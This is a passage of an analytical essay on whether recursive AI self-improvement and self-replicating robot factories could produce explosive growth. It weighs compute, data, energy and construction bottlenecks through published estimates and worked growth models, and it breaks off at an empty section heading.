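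These estimates diverge further as AI labour gets faster. Suppose, as a simplification, that the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of research labour. If a fivefold speed-up in labour doubles the pace of progress, a hundredfold speed-up makes it about seven times as fast. If doubling takes an eightfold speed-up, a hundredfold speed-up makes progress a little under five times as fast. If it takes a fortyfold speed-up, as Anthropic's estimate seems to imply, the figure is only about 2.4 times. A strict limit on experiments would be worse than any of these, since at some point extra labour would no longer speed up progress.

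METR's finding that progress roughly doubled in speed is some evidence against the most pessimistic estimate. If that estimate is right, either Anthropic's staff became far more productive within months, or much of the extra speed came from something other than AI labour, such as more chips. Both are possible, and the redactions make it hard to tell whether either happened.

Davidson answers the compute argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), partly by arguing that better algorithms reduce the computing that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing, the same chips can train twice as many. AI researchers could also reorganise their work around scarce chips by testing ideas at small scale, stopping bad runs early and learning more from each result. Forethought adds that developers can try some improvements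 made after the main training run within a day, and that selected improvements of this kind have improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in computing would.

Some evidence supports the first part of the reply. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these figures don't translate into equally large savings on real training runs.

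It is more doubtful whether small experiments can replace large ones. Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. If that is typical, researchers will have to keep running large experiments, and the limited supply of chips will slow progress sooner.

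Hardware could limit digital self-improvement even if robots play no part in the research. At first, the limit would come from the existing stock of chips. Robots would matter later, if AI developers needed more factories than human workers could build in time.

### Whether a digital system can learn what it needs

Another objection is that even with unlimited chips, an AI can't learn something that nobody has recorded and that it can't observe. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) describes the disagreement between optimists, including Davidson, and sceptics, including Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

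Davidson expects AI to find a way to learn from much less data, since people already do. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. An AI that had learned law, games and drug discovery quickly would probably have found a general method. It might then need only a small sample of real-world tasks to confirm that the method worked there too.

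Reed replies that much of the data for AI research itself doesn't exist yet. Running a large computing cluster or a chip factory depends on skills that people have never written down, and some of the relevant studies still have to be done. Reed suspects that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, AI developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to learn from those recordings would fail. Such delays could add several years.

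The teenager is a weaker example than it looks, because people have spent some sixteen years moving around, judging distances and watching traffic before they take a driving lesson. The 20 hours show how quickly someone with that background can add a skill, not how quickly a system trained only on digital tasks could do so. Amin and colleagues' robots needed hundreds of practice attempts on each task, even after extensive demonstrations.

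The history of self-driving cars is better evidence for the sceptics. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that self-driving cars also learned from repeated attempts but took decades, because safety and practical limits slowed each round. Synthetic data may not solve this problem, since a model that doesn't yet capture how a messy environment behaves can't generate accurate data about it. However, the slow progress of self-driving cars doesn't show that a much better learner would be equally slow.

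A more radical objection is that a system without a body can't become generally intelligent. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensing and acting. If so, a purely digital system could improve only so far, however many chips it had, and robots would be a central part of self-improvement.

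The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the general claim in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He argues that a being with no senses could still think, so a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it lacks thought or understanding. The experiment on supervising stronger models also counts against a strict version of Brooks's claim, at least for research, because the agents formed and tested hypotheses without bodies. They had learned from text written by people with bodies, so embodied experience may have been necessary at some stage. But if AI systems can get enough of it from text, they don't have to wait for robots to gather it again.

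The second view requires only that digital AI can learn to do AI research, not that it understand everything a body could teach it. Current evidence supports this reasonably well, except for the choice of research directions.

### How far behind robots could fall

Supporters of this view can accept that robots may lag far behind. Forethought puts the feedback loop that depends on robots last. Anthropic expects that robotics "might quickly follow" recursive improvement in digital AI, but gives no timetable and notes that the parts of a process that haven't sped up eventually limit the whole. According to Transformer, both camps mostly agree that even a fully general AI would have to wait for experiments that can't be rushed or run in parallel.

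A better digital researcher would shorten some physical work more than other work. At one minute per practice attempt, a learning method that needed 30 attempts instead of 300 would let one robot compare fifty variants in about 25 hours instead of more than ten days. But faster learning would not by itself reduce the thousands of trials needed to confirm a small gain in an already reliable robot. Those trials also require working robots, which have to be built.

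## The view that robots building robots would start slowly and then compound

On the third view, the production loop trails the software loop for years, but output can then keep doubling until energy, materials or politics limit it. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) set out this argument in *The Industrial Explosion*, named for the accelerating growth in physical production once robots and factories can make more of themselves without human labour. A network of robot arms, furnaces, cranes and excavators, directed by AI, would make the parts for more of the same machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

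### Why the production loop starts late

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking before manual work, because AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy and data about physical work is expensive to gather. They also expect the production loop to run more slowly once it starts, partly because robots improve more slowly than AI. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots every one to four years. They first estimated that computing per dollar doubles about every two years, but Davidson later agreed with a commenter that the chart they cited shows four or five. Chips may therefore improve no faster than robots, though algorithms still improve faster.

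The other reason is that robots take longer to copy than software. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies of it almost at once, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design. The delay would be shorter for machines that already exist and need only better software. Another commenter argued that this is true of drones and Tesla's cars.

Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones that monitor their work and give advice. They guess that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office staff moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10.

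A tenfold rise in output of the same goods looks doubtful. One commenter noted that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so directing their workers better could add little output, and factories need that metal to make finished goods. The commenter thought a tenfold rise in the value of output was feasible if factories switched from cars and appliances to robots, which use less material for their price.

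In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, so robots build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things from the molecular scale up and copy themselves within days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI developers might skip a stage.

### Two estimates of the first doubling time

The first estimate asks how long today's factories would take to produce as much capital as they contain. In 2022, US manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value added (the value of its output minus the materials and services it bought):

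5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

The published text gives both amounts in billions, which must be a mistake. All private equipment and structures in the United States are worth about $27 trillion according to official figures, and manufacturing must account for more than 0.02% of that.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the result. Building factories quickly costs more, and their calculation leaves out labour costs, but automated factories could run at night. They also guess that superb AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

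Strictly, 2.1 years is a payback time. New machines start producing before the full set is finished, so with continuous reinvestment the doubling time would be 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital wore out each year, doubling would take about 1.7 years. Two years is therefore a reasonable starting figure, but the step from two years to one depends heavily on the guess about AI management.

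The second estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn its own cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night (three times the hours) and is twice as productive would earn $240,000. At a cost of $100,000:

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

Their summary table prints this ratio upside down, with the wage on top, but the worked example has it the right way round.

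Five months is too short, because the $100,000 covers only rent on factory space. If robot numbers are to keep doubling, someone has to build new factories, and each factory has to pay for itself within about one doubling time instead of the usual ten years or so. Let f be the share of a robot's cost that pays for factory space. The doubling time T, in years, then has to satisfy

T = 0.42 × [(1 − f) + f × 10/T]

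If f is 30%, which is a guess, T is about 15 months. If factory space were the whole cost, T would be about two years. Davidson and Hadshar similarly estimate one to two years, then halve it because they assume that about half of a robot's cost pays for human thinking that AI could do. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

Their main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but their appendix ends with a less precise estimate, "order of a few years". Either would be fast by present standards. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and yearly production now doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*.

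### The Von Neumann growth rate

Both estimates treat "capital" as one thing, but a robot factory needs steel, the steel mill needs electricity, and the power station needs machinery. In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, follows these links through the whole economy to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate. This is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

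With a single good, the calculation is short. Suppose each unit of capital produces v units of new capital a year and a fraction δ of the stock wears out. Then

g = v − δ, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g

Now suppose there are two goods, machines and steel. A machine can either build one new machine a year, using one load of steel, or make one load of steel a year. Nothing wears out. If steel were free, the stock of machines would grow at a rate of 1 a year. But machines have to make the steel too, which takes half of them. A hundred machines then add new ones at a rate of 50 a year, so g is 0.5 and the doubling time is about 1.4 years. Any other split would leave either steel or machines idle.

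For a whole economy, x lists the yearly output of every industry, and the same balance reads

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here Ax is the materials that industries use up, Dx is the capital that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g, where B gives the capital stock required per unit of yearly output. Nothing is left for households. A theorem about matrices with no negative entries guarantees that one mix of industries gives the fastest steady growth. The growth rate of that mix is called the Von Neumann rate.

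Binder fills in A, B and D from US government records for 2017, which track 398 industries, and adds two new ones, robots and computing, to replace the workers. In the central case, a $30,000 robot body working around the clock does the physical work of about four people. Binder then adds the other costs one at a time:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year, plants staffed day and night | Growth rate per year, plants that never stop |
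|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing in place of workers | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

A rate of 0.59 means doubling in 1.2 years, and 0.95 means doubling in about nine months. Including consumption lengthens these doubling times to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two columns, since even robots have to let equipment cool and replace cutting tools.

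The method clearly improves on the two rough estimates, and it gives broadly similar answers for other rich countries. With free labour and less detailed data, it gives 0.39 for Germany, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. But two of the corrections in the table look small.

If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate with plants staffed day and night falls by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and doubling takes 18 months instead of ten and a half. Binder (2026), though, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that such an increase would not change growth significantly. The higher cost is plausible for robot bodies. It would raise the assumed price from $30,000 to $300,000, and Binder puts today's humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though some small ones sell for far less.

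The other is energy. The rate falls only to 0.70 in the table's third row. When Binder replaces all fossil fuels, the rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, using costs projected for 2030 and not counting construction delays. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed. A fully electric economy would probably double in somewhat under two years, and no faster without cheaper technology.

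### What construction delays do

In the simplest model, capital starts working as soon as someone makes it. If it takes a time L to come into use, the machines arriving today are those that a smaller economy started building L years ago. In the third part of the series, Binder works this out for one good. Ignoring wear, the growth rate has to satisfy

g = v × e^(−gL)

When the delay L is short compared with the doubling time, g is close to v. When L is long, g depends mostly on L, and more productive machines raise g only a little.

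The full model behaves similarly. With equipment available at once, a six-month delay for buildings lowers the annual growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, a one-year delay lowers it to 0.60, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.49. Even with the two-year delay, the economy doubles in about 17 months, less than the delay. Each delay is the average time that materials wait for a project to be finished. Because materials arrive throughout construction, this is about half the construction time, so a two-year delay corresponds to a four-year project. Most factories take one or two years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

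Output can double in less time than it takes to build a factory if each generation of building multiplies output by more than two. The doubling time is the length of a generation divided by log₂ of the factor by which output grows in that generation. In the forum discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's paper, a commenter objected that new mines take years to build. Davidson replied that a three-year building time doesn't prevent yearly doubling, because builders can start enough mines at once to have eight times as many three years later. The doubling time is then three years divided by log₂ 8, or one year.

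The reply works for construction, but the commenter's figures also included more than ten years of exploration and feasibility studies and almost two years of planning and permits. With a lead time of 14 years, yearly doubling would require miners to prepare about 16,000 times today's capacity in advance, which is impossible. Either exploration must become much faster, or the first several doublings must rely on deposits that geologists have already found.

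### Changing what the economy makes

The growth rates in the table apply to an economy that already produces the mix of goods needed for the fastest growth, which is very different from what today's economy produces. Binder calculates that machinery is 1.1% of current US output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy, while construction would rise from 4.7% to almost 20%.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a computer program to estimate how long the change would take. The program calculates what each of 71 industries should make and build at every moment, while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. In the results, machinery and metals double within months, because a growing economy needs far more of them than the United States now makes. Energy grows the slowest of the essential industries, because it is already large and power stations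 tie up a lot of capital.

| Share of output reinvested | Years to double and quadruple energy output, no delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 and 4.5 | 4.3 and 6.6 | 5.8 and 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 and 6.6 | 5.3 and 8.5 | 6.7 and more than 10 |

This is the slow start the third view predicts. With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3. Converting existing buildings hardly helps, since people are using most of them and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing. Robots limit growth less than energy does. With plants running day and night, the model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

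In a simpler model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate robot economy, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%. Because the robot economy soon does most of its own investing, a much smaller share delays growth by several years but doesn't change the eventual growth rate.

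These models begin on the day AI and robots can do every job, so they leave out the years it takes to reach that point. Binder acknowledges that investors may hesitate and that the first automated building sites will be slow. On the other hand, companies may already have moved a good deal of production towards robots and machinery by then.

### How growth could speed up

So far, each doubling takes about as long as the last once the economy has the right mix. Recursive self-improvement requires that making robots lead to better ways of making them, not just to more robots of the same kind.

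Some gains need no new technology. Firms chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they use few workers and durable machines. A robot economy would do better with more workers and less durable machines. Binder finds that the Von Neumann rate of US production methods has more than halved since 1947 because firms have steadily replaced workers with equipment. A steel mill of that era, with fifty workers and less machinery per ton of steel, would suit an economy where labour costs almost nothing. Removing offices, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and returning to older methods would together bring the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is confident about removing offices but much less confident about how flimsy the equipment could be.

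These are one-off gains. Continuing acceleration would have to come from learning curves, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. If robots and the factories that make them become half as expensive, the same output builds twice as many, and the growth rate roughly doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve a cost. Hardware industries need 1 to 2.5, energy industries 2 to 10, and the economy as a whole about 3. For robots they found only one estimate, a single doubling, from an investment firm that doesn't publish its data. They settled on a range of one to five doublings for robots.

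Their list also gives 0.2 for computer chips, but according to a footnote, that number measures research spending instead of units made. A commenter suggested that chip costs fall by 20 to 30% with each doubling of units made, so halving them would take two or three doublings. On that measure, chips look much like other hardware.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The total time for all future doublings is

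3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 6 years

In the model, output would be infinite after six years, which is singular growth. Physical production can't do that, so at some point a floor must stop the doubling time from shrinking. The table compares the series with no floor to one where the doubling time stops at six and a half weeks:

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Years to infinite output, no floor | Years to reach the floor | Growth in output by then |
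|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 8-fold |
| 3 | 6 | 5.25 | 512-fold |
| 5 | 10 | 8.75 | About 33,000-fold |

After that, output would still grow about 256-fold a year, but the growth rate would stop rising. With a floor of one year, the growth rate would never rise.

Construction delays weaken the acceleration well before any such floor. By the one-good formula, an economy with v at 0.8 and a half-year delay doubles in 14 months. If capital becomes eight times cheaper but the delay stays the same, the doubling time falls to just under four months. An eightfold speedup would bring it below two months, but for that, learning would have to shorten construction times as well as cut costs.

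In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that software progress on a fixed stock of chips can slow down even if AI does all the research. An industry that copies its own workers, by contrast, grows exponentially even with no learning, and any steady learning makes its growth rate rise over time. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude from growth models that fully automating production would sharply raise growth by itself, whereas automating research might not.

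Superintelligent AI might learn more from each robot built than people would. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's paper thought it would need fewer doublings of cumulative production to halve costs. Davidson at first expected a one-time gain, where AI would get costs as low after 10 billion robots as people would after 100 billion, and then follow the same curve. The commenter asked whether ten-year-olds running a robot company would also end up on Tesla's curve, only later. Davidson thought they would get stuck early, and conceded that human engineers might also get stuck where better minds would not. Nobody has data on this, so the one-to-five range probably understates the uncertainty.

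### How low the floor might be

Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for the fastest possible doubling time. Some bacteria double within hours but can't carry out complicated instructions. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats take about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

They also check whether robots could get that fast before Earth can support no more of them. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10¹⁴ robots using 100 watts each. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, so reaching that limit would take a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it falls from a year to about eight hours. If it halves after every doubling, it falls to less than a second. No factory could work at that speed, so the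 calculation mainly shows that a learning curve can't hold over such a range.

Critics challenged the biological comparison from both sides. One asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible replicator, and Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Another argued that animals double quickly because they eat ready-made compounds. This commenter estimated that building a kilogram of animal takes about 1 megajoule, while building a kilogram of industrial equipment takes about 100, and that the equipment handles only 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. Dividing the energy by the power gives the equipment a doubling time of between four months and three years.

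Davidson's counterexample was duckweed, a floating plant that makes its own food from sunlight. The commenter cited measured doubling times of 1.3 to 4.5 days for duckweed, but noted that it takes carbon and minerals from air and water, whereas industry has to extract metal from rock. That distinction seems fair. Duckweed shows that matter can copy itself in days, but it provides little evidence about how fast a system that has to smelt steel and make chips could do so.

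Engineering suggests a longer minimum doubling time, at least for familiar technology. Binder's third part lists steps that robots can't rush, such as concrete hardening and the conditioning of industrial catalysts. Smaller machines might avoid some of these delays. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a machine shop built at one-fifth scale could copy itself in about five weeks, because most processes speed up as they shrink, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. Such a shop, which nobody has built, could later make full-sized goods.

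### Energy and raw materials

Solar power might also limit how fast robot factories could multiply. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, and argued that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself any faster. The minimum is actually somewhat shorter, because new panels generate power while the next ones are being made. If all their energy went into making more panels, their number would double in 0.69 of the payback time, or between eight months and almost three years. But the factory needs energy for everything else too, so doubling would take longer than that. Others replied that thinner panels would need much less energy to make, so the limit would loosen as panels improve.

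Binder's calculations are fairly reassuring about minerals over the first few doublings. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper would become harder to mine. In an economy ten times today's size, copper ore would contain about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now, and miners would need roughly 3.3 times as much equipment per ton of copper. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though. Only oil would run short early, since the remaining reserves could supply a doubling of the capital stock but not a fivefold increase. If mining and drilling of every kind needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.32.

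Davidson responds to worries about materials by arguing that shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found new deposits, substitutes and ways to use less, and that robots would supply more labour for all three. A commenter argued that since the economy has grown by four or five factors of ten in the past 10,000 years, a shortage that halted growth within the next factor of ten would be surprising, but one within the next three factors of ten would not. This is a better use of the record, which is good evidence that materials would allow the first few doublings of the robot population but weak evidence that they would allow the 30 needed to fill the planet with robots.

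Computer chips may be a tighter limit than any mineral. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the hardest step, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital a robot economy needs, but had not studied the matter in detail and agreed that inefficient AI could slow growth considerably. Chips could still limit growth despite their small share of the total cost, because a factory can't replace missing chips with extra steel.

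### Reinvestment, politics and full automation

The first robot doubling times assume that the economy reinvests everything. Davidson pointed out in the discussion that people now consume about 80% of output, and that if this continued, doubling would take five times as long. Even that is optimistic, because part of the remaining 20% only replaces what wears out. Binder expects much higher reinvestment once robots make it worthwhile, since extra factories are of little use today without people to staff them. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

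Growth also depends on demand for the output. One commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that factories can grow by supplying other factories, and that their owners might compete for military power. The commenter replied that an arms race is a specific scenario and not how economies normally grow. This objection is reasonable, at least for the later doublings. There is enough ordinary demand for the first few. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

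Governments could ban robots that build robots. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely, because every country would have to keep to it, and a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than one that didn't. This argument about incentives is much less solid than the calculations about steel and machinery. Someone who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the work as a whole shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the wider debate, also warns against high confidence, partly because the forecasts apply growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

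Full automation is the assumption that matters most for embodied AI. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate a robot, and that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. Those machines show that crude hands can do a lot under good control, but their operators had bodies of their own and years of practice using them. If AI needs long physical practice to reach the same level in each trade, then when robots can build robots without human labor depends on how fast they learn from that practice, and these growth rates don't apply until then.

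Automation could also stop just short of complete. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that it ignored Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much the whole can. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, which would take roughly a decade in the transition model, and Binder expects AI to master the remaining tasks by then. The argument also assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining task, which is more plausible for tidying a building site than for maintaining the machines in a chip factory.

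## How much one slow step can hold back the rest

The three views disagree about what happens when most of a loop speeds up and one step does not. In a robotics lab, that step might stay slow because a round of trials takes a week however good the software gets, or because the lab owns only ten robots. The week is a fixed delay and the ten robots are a fixed supply, and the two affect growth differently. Ord's mathematics of intelligence explosions deals with fixed delays, while growth economics deals with fixed supplies.

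### Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

In the paper for Forethought, Ord starts from an equation common to many models of recursive self-improvement:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the system's capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly current capability affects the rate of improvement. If r is 1, the rate is proportional to capability and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get steadily shorter.

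If r = 2, k = 1 and capability starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. All the doublings together take one unit, so capability passes every finite number before then. If r = 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and all of them together take about 15 times as long as the first. Davidson and Houlden use r for a different quantity in their software estimate, although its threshold is also 1. If doubling research labour doubles the pace of research, their estimate of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.17 here.

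It may seem odd that r could exceed 1 when ideas get harder to find. In a model that builds on work by the economist Charles Jones, AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and

r = 1 + λ − β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra research labour speeds things up. More efficient AI means more AI researchers on the same chips, and that contributes the λ. Growth is singular in this model whenever λ is larger than β.

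Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. If a model predicts infinite capability by a certain date, something the model leaves out must limit growth by then. Ord also shows that capability could grow faster than any exponential yet stay finite at every date, a possibility the power-law form hides. This happens if dA/dt equals A × log A.

### Why a minimum turn time rules out a singularity

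The equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real loop moves in steps. A lab finishes a system and only then uses it to build the next. In Ord's step-by-step version, each turn adds an amount that depends on the current level:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose f(A) is A², the counterpart of r = 2, capability again starts at 1, and each turn takes a month. The continuous equation reaches infinity at the end of the first month, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The stepwise version then goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and after seven months it is at about 10²⁶. It eventually overtakes any exponential, because it multiplies capability by a larger factor each month (2, then 3, then 7, then 43), while an exponential's factor stays the same. But it is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many turns come before then and each adds a finite amount. The same is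 true if turns get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, since that minimum limits how many fit in a year.

Ord's theorem covers turns of any length. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth turn and ΔAₙ the amount it adds. Growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

If the turns take 1 year, then ½, then ¼ and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding just 1 each time is enough for a singularity. If they instead take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit. A lab would complete 82 turns in the first five years and 12,366 in the first ten, but the number would be finite at any date, so larger gains per turn couldn't produce a singularity.

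The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the first kind in 1985. In it, AI does all the work of making chips faster and runs on those chips. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so an endless series of doublings would fit within four years. Ord notes that factories need time to produce each new generation of chips, particularly when the manufacturing method is new, so the doubling time would eventually stop halving.

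### A physical step inside the loop

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any useful loop could take close to zero time. Continued self-improvement might shorten each loop substantially, but probably only down to some minimum time. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things.

Suppose one cycle of robot learning takes 24 weeks at first, including both digital work and physical trials. Each cycle halves the digital work needed in the next, but the trials always take the same amount of time, so no cycle can be shorter than its trials.

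| Physical trials in each turn | Turns completed in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinitely many, by week 48 | – | – |
| 1 week | 6 | 52 | 52 |
| 12 weeks | 2 | 4 | 5 |

If each turn improves capability by 5%, capability would grow by 11% a year at the original pace. It would eventually grow 12.6-fold a year if each turn needed one week of trials, or about 24% a year if each needed twelve. One week of trials per turn therefore rules out a singularity but still allows fast growth. If the gain per turn also rose over time, growth could still be faster than any exponential. Growth is slow only if the physical step is long or the gains are small.

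The middle row of the table follows a pattern that Ord finds quite plausible for AI research in general. Growth starts out exponential at human speed, accelerates as turns get shorter, and becomes a faster exponential once they can't shrink further. Eventually capability levels off near some ceiling. In a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would fit a decade of progress into each year.

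A physical step slows improvement more if it lengthens as the robot improves, and careful testing does, because a more reliable robot needs more trials. Let A be the average number of attempts between failures. By the trial formula for comparing two policies, confirming that a revision has doubled A takes about 94 × A trials, counting both versions. At a minute per trial on one robot, A therefore rises by 1 every 94 minutes, however reliable the robot already is. This is linear growth, the case r = 0. After a year of nonstop testing, a robot that began with one failure in ten attempts would fail about once in 5,600.

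Better software makes that line steeper, because larger gains take fewer trials to confirm. A steady supply of revisions that each cut failures tenfold would raise A about 40 times as fast. The line would still be straight unless the lab added robots, relied on rougher checks or learned more from each trial.

How fast this improvement looks also depends on the measure. Going from one failure in 10 attempts to one in 5,600 is a 560-fold gain in attempts per failure, but a rise in success rate from 90% to 99.98%. Ord warns about measures like attempts per failure, because the time between failures can go to infinity just because the success rate has reached 100%.

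### When extra digital input stops helping

Suppose a lab's research output Y depends on digital input D, such as AI research labour, and physical input P, such as robot time. Economists often describe such a combination with this production function:

Y = [(1 − s) × D^((σ−1)/σ) + s × P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

All three quantities start at 1, and s is the physical share of costs at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, the lab needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so extra digital input alone adds nothing. Between 0 and 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. Above 1, enough of either could replace the other.

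Now let digital input rise 1,000-fold while robot time stays fixed:

| σ | Physical share half: output after the rise | Output with unlimited digital input | Physical share a tenth: output after the rise | Output with unlimited digital input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (weak complements) | 17-fold | 512-fold | 370-fold | Billion-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2-fold | 9.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.3 (strong complements) | 1.35-fold | 1.35-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold |

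If digital and physical inputs are strong complements, the first few-fold increase in digital input brings nearly all the benefit. The lab benefits greatly from the extra AI labour when they are weak complements, although its output still rises far less than 1,000-fold.

A fixed supply of a strong complement to AI labour, such as robots, is a harsher constraint than a minimum turn time. With a one-week trial, each turn can still add more than the last, but a fixed supply of robots limits how much research the lab can do in any week. Extra AI labour then has no effect, so λ drops out of the equation for r, and r falls to 1 − β. Since β is above zero, r is below one, and growth becomes slower than exponential until the lab gets more robots or uses them better.

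*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Acceleration can sustain itself if a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, with staff and computing held constant. Efficiency affects that pace directly, and also indirectly by making AI more capable and therefore better at research. The strength of the indirect effect is the product of the elasticities at each step, so a single elasticity near zero is enough to nearly eliminate it.

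In the production function, when σ (the elasticity of substitution between digital and physical inputs) is below 1, each 1% increase in digital input raises output by a smaller percentage as digital input grows. If physical inputs make up half of costs, 1% more digital input at first raises output by 0.5%. After digital input has grown 1,000-fold, another 1% raises output by about 0.32% if σ is 0.9, and by only 0.001% if σ is 0.5.

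Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration in the software loop would sustain itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents and think it has been rising lately. This is compatible with METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled in speed, since companies have also been adding chips. They also warn that AI could get much better at AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. Robotics may well be an example, because a robot can't learn how a wet cardboard box behaves from a more efficient training algorithm alone.

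### Whether automation can outrun the bottleneck

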